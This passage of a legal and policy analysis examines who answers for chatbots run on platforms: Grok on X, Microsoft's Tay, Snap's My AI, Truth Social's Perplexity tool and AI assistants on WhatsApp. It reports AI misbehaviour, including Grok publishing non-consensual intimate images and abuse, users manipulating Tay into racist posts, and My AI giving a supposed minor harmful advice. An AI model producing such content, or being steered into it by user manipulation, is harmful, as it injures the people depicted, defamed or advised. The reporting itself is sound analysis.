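A covered platform is a website or app that serves the public and either mainly provides a forum for users' content, as X plainly does, or regularly publishes non-consensual intimate images as part of its business. X must remove a qualifying picture whether a person, @grok or an unrelated bot posted it, so the victim does not need to know who operates the account.

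The removal duty probably does not apply to xAI. Running an account on X does not make xAI a platform, and the Grok app mainly gives private answers. The FTC could try to show that publishing such images had become a regular part of xAI's business. But the January 2026 wave came before the duty took effect, and xAI would point to the restrictions it added later. xAI can still delete a picture that @grok posted, so a victim may want to write to both companies.

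The duty also covers only the reported picture and identical copies of it, so if Grok makes a new picture from the same photograph, the woman has to send another request. She cannot sue X under the Act for missing the deadline, because only the FTC can enforce that duty. X might invoke Section 230 against the FTC, but a court would be unlikely to let a general immunity override a specific duty that Congress created later.

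A separate part of the Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images, with up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Section 230 does not protect against federal criminal charges. The offence readily covers a user who posts a fake nude picture of a colleague. xAI would argue that nobody at the company knew of a particular picture when @grok published it. That defence is stronger in a criminal case than it was against the Hamburg injunction.

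### SpaceX's reserve

SpaceX has set aside about $530 million for litigation, only part of it for claims connected with Grok. Under American accounting rules, a company must record such a reserve when it considers a loss probable and can reasonably estimate it. Recording a reserve is not an admission of liability, and the amount excludes claims that the company considers only possible or cannot yet estimate.

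The reserve is therefore a poor guide to what the images will cost. At Virginia's rate of $2,500, about 212,000 violations would use it all up, including the part meant for other disputes. A ruling that Section 230 protects xAI could remove many of the private claims, but probably not those over the companies' own promises. The reserve is small for SpaceX as a whole, about 0.04% of the group's value at the February merger. It also covers the group's exposure whichever subsidiary loses, so the separation between subsidiaries matters less to SpaceX's shareholders than to X Corp.'s defence.

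## When host and developer are unrelated: Tay, My AI, Truth Social and WhatsApp

Unlike SpaceX's subsidiaries, companies with different owners have to agree on who pays for a lawsuit, which they do by contract. Four such arrangements help show what common ownership changes. Microsoft ran its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016. Snap runs My AI inside its own app, Snapchat, on models it rents. Trump Media added a search tool from the AI firm Perplexity to its platform, Truth Social. Several AI companies offered assistants on WhatsApp until its owner, Meta, told them to leave.

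Tay is the most similar to @grok because it posted publicly. The other three mostly answer one person at a time, so a false answer spreads less.

### Tay on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 as @TayandYou. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes a bot designed to chat like a good-natured young American woman. The profile identified Tay as Microsoft's AI. Users soon found that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to, and it also produced racist posts of its own.

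Microsoft stopped Tay after about 16 hours. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. The article's statement that Microsoft "suspended the Twitter account" is loosely worded, since only Twitter could suspend an account the way X suspended @grok in August 2025. Microsoft took the bot offline and deleted the worst posts, as any account holder can. Twitter does not appear to have removed any posts, locked the account or publicly explained anything.

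The apology, Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), appeared on the company's blog two days after the launch. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, wrote that the tweets "do not represent who we are or what we stand for". He blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", as quoted in BBC's *Tay*, but also took responsibility for not foreseeing it. xAI has also blamed users. Its July 2025 apology came from the account that had posted the abuse, whereas readers could easily tell Microsoft's named executive, writing on a company blog, from the chatbot.

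A week after the launch, Microsoft switched Tay back on by accident during a test. The bot repeatedly told its followers that they were too fast and should take a rest, until Microsoft took it offline again and made the account private.

Twitter's terms at the time made account holders responsible for their posts, allowed Twitter to remove posts or suspend accounts, and capped Twitter's liability to a user at $100 or whatever the user had paid in the previous six months. The cap would not have bound someone Tay had defamed, but Section 230 would have protected Twitter anyway, so Microsoft was the only realistic defendant. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later recalled that Taylor Swift's lawyers had also written to Microsoft to object to the bot's name.

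The Tay case weakens the argument that X was slow to act on @grok in July 2025 because it favoured a sister company. Twitter had no stake in Tay, yet left it online for about as long as X left @grok. The comparison is rough, because Tay was new and Twitter moderated less in 2016 than it did a few years later. Still, a host may fail to suspend a bot simply because the host is slow or expects the developer to deal with the problem.

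An unrelated host can also act quickly. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent removed two chatbots from its messaging service QQ after they had given unpatriotic answers. One was Microsoft's XiaoIce, Tay's Chinese predecessor, which had told users that its dream was to go to America. Tencent pointed out that independent companies supplied the bots. The Chinese government holds platforms to account for political content, and that threat probably explains Tencent's speed better than the lack of common ownership does.

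### My AI: the host rents a model

Snap released My AI to paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and to all Snapchat users on 19 April. The bot appears in the list of chats, as a friend would. It first ran on OpenAI's technology, and Snap later added Google's models. Snap is thus both host and account operator, while OpenAI and Google supply the underlying technology.

At launch, Snap warned that people could trick My AI into saying almost anything, and added "sorry in advance!" This was a disclaimer, but Snap also apologised for the bot as its own product. Snap controlled much of the bot's behaviour too. After researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl received advice about a trip with a much older man, Snap began telling the model the user's age range, without having to wait for OpenAI to train a new model.

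My AI came closest to a scandal over a public post in August 2023, when it posted a one-second video of what looked like a wall and then stopped answering people. Snap said there had been a temporary outage, and OpenAI did not have to explain anything because the account belonged to Snap.

The ICO opened an investigation in June 2023. Before a company uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk, it must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of how it will use the data, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the risk. If a high risk remains, it must consult the regulator before it starts. ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) gave the provisional view that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK.

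Snap then revised the assessment. In its final decision of 21 May 2024, the ICO (2024) concluded that the version of 22 November 2023 met the legal requirements and that Snap had not broken the duty to consult. The regulator issued no enforcement notice, and Snap paid no fine. According to Slaughter and May's *Insights from the ICO’s Snap decision on genAI enforcement*, the first four versions had been inadequate. Snap had therefore offered the bot for almost nine months, seven of them to everyone on Snapchat, before it had a compliant assessment. In the ICO's (2024) closing statement, an official called the case a "warning shot for industry", but Snap faced little beyond paperwork and legal fees.

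The case nevertheless produced an assessment of the whole service, because the duty to assess fell on Snap alone. X Corp. and xAI each assessed Grok, but neither assessment properly covered the pictures that @grok would publish.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced on 16 January 2025 that it had referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department. *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) says the complaint concerns the deployment of My AI and the "allegedly resulting risks and harms to young users", but gives no details of the harms. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025) explains that the FTC has to refer a case if a company has violated a settlement or if the FTC wants civil penalties.

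Three commissioners voted for the announcement, and the two Republicans were absent. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, called the meeting "farcical" in his *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025). He objected that the commission normally keeps such referrals secret until somebody files the complaint in court. He became the commission's chairman four days later. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued, so no court has examined the allegations.

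### Why both regulators chose Snap

The British duty falls on the controller of the data. Snap decided to offer a chatbot to teenagers, decided what data to give it and wrote the notices that users saw. A supplier that handles data on a customer's instructions has duties of its own, but it does not have to assess the customer's service.

The American investigation focused on Snap partly because it grew out of a check on whether Snap was obeying a 2014 settlement about misleading statements on privacy. OpenAI was not a party to that settlement.

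Regulators can still question and investigate model makers. In September 2025, the FTC demanded information about chatbots that act as companions from Snap, OpenAI, xAI and others. The ICO is investigating xAI over Grok. But xAI deals with the public directly, through its app and @grok, while My AI users deal with Snap.

The same distinction would help the man in the riot example if My AI had accused him. In an American court, Snap could try to name OpenAI as the other information content provider, just as X can name xAI. But Snap writes the bot's instructions, filters its answers and presents them as My AI's, so it would struggle to deny that it helped develop them. A German court might well follow the Hamm judgment about the chatbot on a medical website and hold Snap responsible for the bot it presents to the public. In both countries Snap is in a weaker position than X, although it does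 not share an owner with the developer, because a host's exposure depends more on whether it runs the bot than on who owns the model.

### Truth Social: the host picks the sources

In August 2025 Trump Media, in which Donald Trump holds the largest stake through a trust, launched a test version of Truth Search AI on Truth Social's website. Users type a question, and Perplexity's technology searches the web and writes an answer with links. Perplexity sells this service to other businesses and lets them list the websites it may or may not search.

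At the launch, Axios put the same questions to Truth Social's tool and Perplexity's own website. The tool relied mostly on Fox News and a few other conservative outlets, while Perplexity's site drew on a much wider range. Even with this restriction, journalists soon got the tool to contradict Trump about tariffs and the 2020 election, presumably because some of the permitted outlets had reported the facts accurately.

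Perplexity told Axios that Truth Social had chosen the sources for its audience. It said it believed in leaving such choices to developers and consumers, and that its own focus was on accurate AI. Trump Media's chief executive, Devin Nunes, promoted the tool, and the company promised to improve it with users' feedback, but Trump Media does not seem to have said whether it would answer for a false reply. Neither company publicly accepted responsibility for the answer as a whole.

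Suppose police arrested the man after the riot and a court later acquitted him. Two permitted outlets reported the arrest, but only a newspaper not on the list reported the acquittal. When someone asks about him, the tool replies that he faces charges for rioting. Both reports of the arrest were accurate when published, and the model summarised them faithfully. The answer is false because Trump Media left the newspaper that reported the acquittal off the list.

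The answer is unclear under American law. Choosing which newspapers to search resembles the editorial selection that Section 230 usually protects. But the company in *Henderson*, the background-check case, risked liability because it had allegedly left out that prosecutors had dropped a charge. The man's lawyers would argue that Trump Media did much the same by excluding the newspaper in advance. If the model had instead invented a conviction that no source mentioned, the stronger claim would be against Perplexity, perhaps together with Trump Media for publishing the answer.

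To learn which of these had happened, he would need the list of permitted sites and the record of the search. The links under an answer show which sites the tool used, but not which ones it was unable to use. Trump Media could remove much of the difficulty by publishing the list.

A developer can also steer answers through their sources, as xAI did in July 2025 when it told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. With Truth Social, outsiders can at least attribute the steering to the host, because they can compare its answers with those on Perplexity's own site. Grok has no neutral version that would let them separate X's wishes from xAI's.

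### WhatsApp: exclusion

A host's strongest power is to refuse a bot altogether. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms under which businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp, barring AI companies from using the connection when AI is the main thing they offer. A hotel could still use a bot to take bookings, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT there. Meta reserved the right to decide "in its sole discretion" which companies the ban covered.

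The ban applied immediately to newcomers and from 15 January 2026 to companies that already had an account. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI had confirmed its WhatsApp contact would stop working after that date. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained. The rule excluded an assistant regardless of its answers, so it had nothing to do with moderation.

Meta's explanation, quoted in Republic World's *WhatsApp Told to End Contractual Terms That Could Shut Rival AI Chatbots* (2025), was that chatbots "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support". This may have been true, since people send an assistant far more messages than they send a business such as a hotel. But in March 2026 Meta readmitted the assistants in much of Europe for a fee, which suggests that its systems could handle them if Meta was paid.

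### The Italian and European cases

The Italian competition authority was already investigating Meta when the ban came. AGCM's *A576*, its announcement of July 2025, concerned Meta's decision to pre-install Meta AI in WhatsApp. In November it added the ban to the case. AGCM (2025) reasoned that Meta dominates the European market for messaging apps, with more than 37 million WhatsApp users in Italy, over half the population, and that shutting out rivals could do lasting damage in two ways:

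- People who find only one assistant in WhatsApp get used to it, and later see little reason to switch.
- Only Meta AI can learn from its conversations with all those people, so it improves while its rivals miss the chance.

Normally, even a dominant company may choose whom it deals with. Under the EU Court of Justice's older case law, it must open its facilities to a competitor only if the competitor cannot do business without them. That would be hard to show for WhatsApp, since ChatGPT has its own app and website. But in February 2025 the Court ruled against Google for keeping another company's app off Android Auto, its system for using a phone's apps on a car's screen. Under that ruling, if a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, excluding a competitor can be illegal even if the competitor could do business without it. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority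 Imposes Interim Measures* applies this reasoning to WhatsApp, which Meta had opened to outside businesses, including AI companies.

This is why it mattered that Meta kept its own assistant. Meta's technical explanation would have been more believable if it had removed every general-purpose chatbot, including Meta AI, because it would have given up that business too. By removing only its competitors, Meta stood to gain their users.

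In December 2025, Italy ordered Meta to suspend the ban, according to AGCM's *A576* (2025). The European Commission had opened its own case that month for the rest of the European Economic Area. It extended that case to Italy in April 2026, which ended the national authority's jurisdiction, according to MLex's *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case* (2026). The Italian authority closed its case on 8 June.

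The next day the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025. In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the European Commission said that Meta had at first sight abused a dominant position and that its new fee was in practice equivalent to the ban. Disobeying the order could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual turnover. The Commission had used this emergency power only once before under the current rules, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019.

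Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the order would last until the investigation ended, or until June 2029 at the latest. She added that half of the complainants were American AI companies.

*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta announced an appeal and complained of "regulatory overreach". Meta objected that some of the world's largest companies would get a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. This objection has become stronger since 1 October 2026, when Meta again began charging businesses for each reply they send to a customer. A small hotel apparently now pays for messages that OpenAI may send to Europeans for free. A moderate fee for everyone would arguably be fairer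 than either the ban or free access, but the Commission found that Meta's fee was too high for its competitors to survive.

The investigation was still open in December 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on the order. The Commission published its full decision in October. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that the competitors did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored real access.

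Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) permits outside assistants only where the law forces Meta to allow them, based on the country of the user's phone number. Providers pay nothing in the European Economic Area and, since 15 October, in Türkiye. In Brazil they pay for each message. Outside assistants remain banned in the United States and most other countries.

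Meta can still enforce its ordinary rules against the assistants it has readmitted. WhatsApp's policy prohibits businesses from using the service to organise crime or cause harm, and the Commission's order restored the old terms, which the assistants must still follow. A host in Meta's position can therefore remove an assistant for its conduct, provided the host would treat its own assistant the same way.

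### What the contracts divide

| Arrangement | Moderation | Shut-off | Disclosure | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Microsoft deleted posts; Twitter could have | Microsoft did it; Twitter could have suspended the account | The profile named Microsoft, which also explained the failure | A victim would have had to sue Microsoft |
| My AI | Snap, with the safeguards built into the rented models | Snap, or a developer by ending its supply | Snap informs users and assesses the risks | Snap first, then whatever it can recover from its suppliers |
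| Truth Search AI | Trump Media chooses the sources; Perplexity runs the model | Either company | Links under the answers, but apparently no list of permitted sites | Uncertain |
| Assistants on WhatsApp | The AI company controls the answers; WhatsApp enforces its usage policy | Either company, within the limits of competition law | Mainly the AI company | Mainly the AI company |

The contracts behind My AI and Truth Search AI do not appear to be public, but standard terms give some idea of what such agreements contain. OpenAI's standard terms make business customers responsible for checking whether answers are accurate. OpenAI promises to cover these customers against claims that its service infringes copyright or other intellectual property, but not against defamation claims. A large customer such as Snap may have negotiated better terms.

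Many businesses use WhatsApp through an intermediary that sets up their accounts and runs the technology, and WhatsApp's terms put the costs on that intermediary. WhatsApp's *Business Terms for Service Providers* make the intermediary "solely responsible" for creating the accounts and giving clients first-line support, while WhatsApp is responsible for its own network. If the intermediary has not got a client to accept WhatsApp's terms, it becomes jointly liable for what the client does and must reimburse WhatsApp, so WhatsApp has a known company to bill for every account.

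Such clauses don't bind an injured outsider, any more than X's terms bind the man in the riot example. But they give a host a reason to keep records, because it will need evidence to get its money back. A lawsuit between host and developer would also make the details public. X and xAI may have similar clauses, but their common owner has little reason to let one subsidiary sue the other, and can rewrite the contract at any time.

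### A stranger's incentives and a sister's

An unrelated host has less to lose by suspending a bot than a host that shares an owner with the bot's developer. Twitter would have lost only one account if it had locked Tay. An unrelated host can also threaten to change suppliers. Snap, which has used models from more than one company, can move My AI to another supplier if the current one is careless. X can hardly threaten to replace Grok with ChatGPT as long as Musk controls both X and Grok's developer.

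An unrelated host, however, knows less about the model. Twitter could see Tay's posts but not the code that produced them, and it could not have repaired the bot. The owner of X and xAI can order each company to share its files with the other, although the confusion around @grok's suspension suggests that the two teams do not always use this access.

A host unrelated to the developer may also be biased if it has its own assistant. Meta, for example, had a commercial reason to remove ChatGPT from WhatsApp. A host may therefore be too lenient with an affiliate's bot and too harsh with a competitor's, and X could be both. When Meta announced its ban, Perplexity's assistant also had an account on X, where it answers questions in public much as @grok does. If X expelled that account and kept @grok, Perplexity could make the same complaint as the developers whose assistants were on WhatsApp, but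 it would first have to prove that X dominates some market, which would be considerably harder.

Perplexity's account would also provide the best test of whether X moderates its affiliate fairly. Both companies' bots automatically reply to strangers on X under the same published rules, but only one bot comes from X's affiliate. A researcher could report equally bad answers by each and record how long X took to act. X could answer the question sooner by publishing its response times for the two accounts, which it does not appear to have done.
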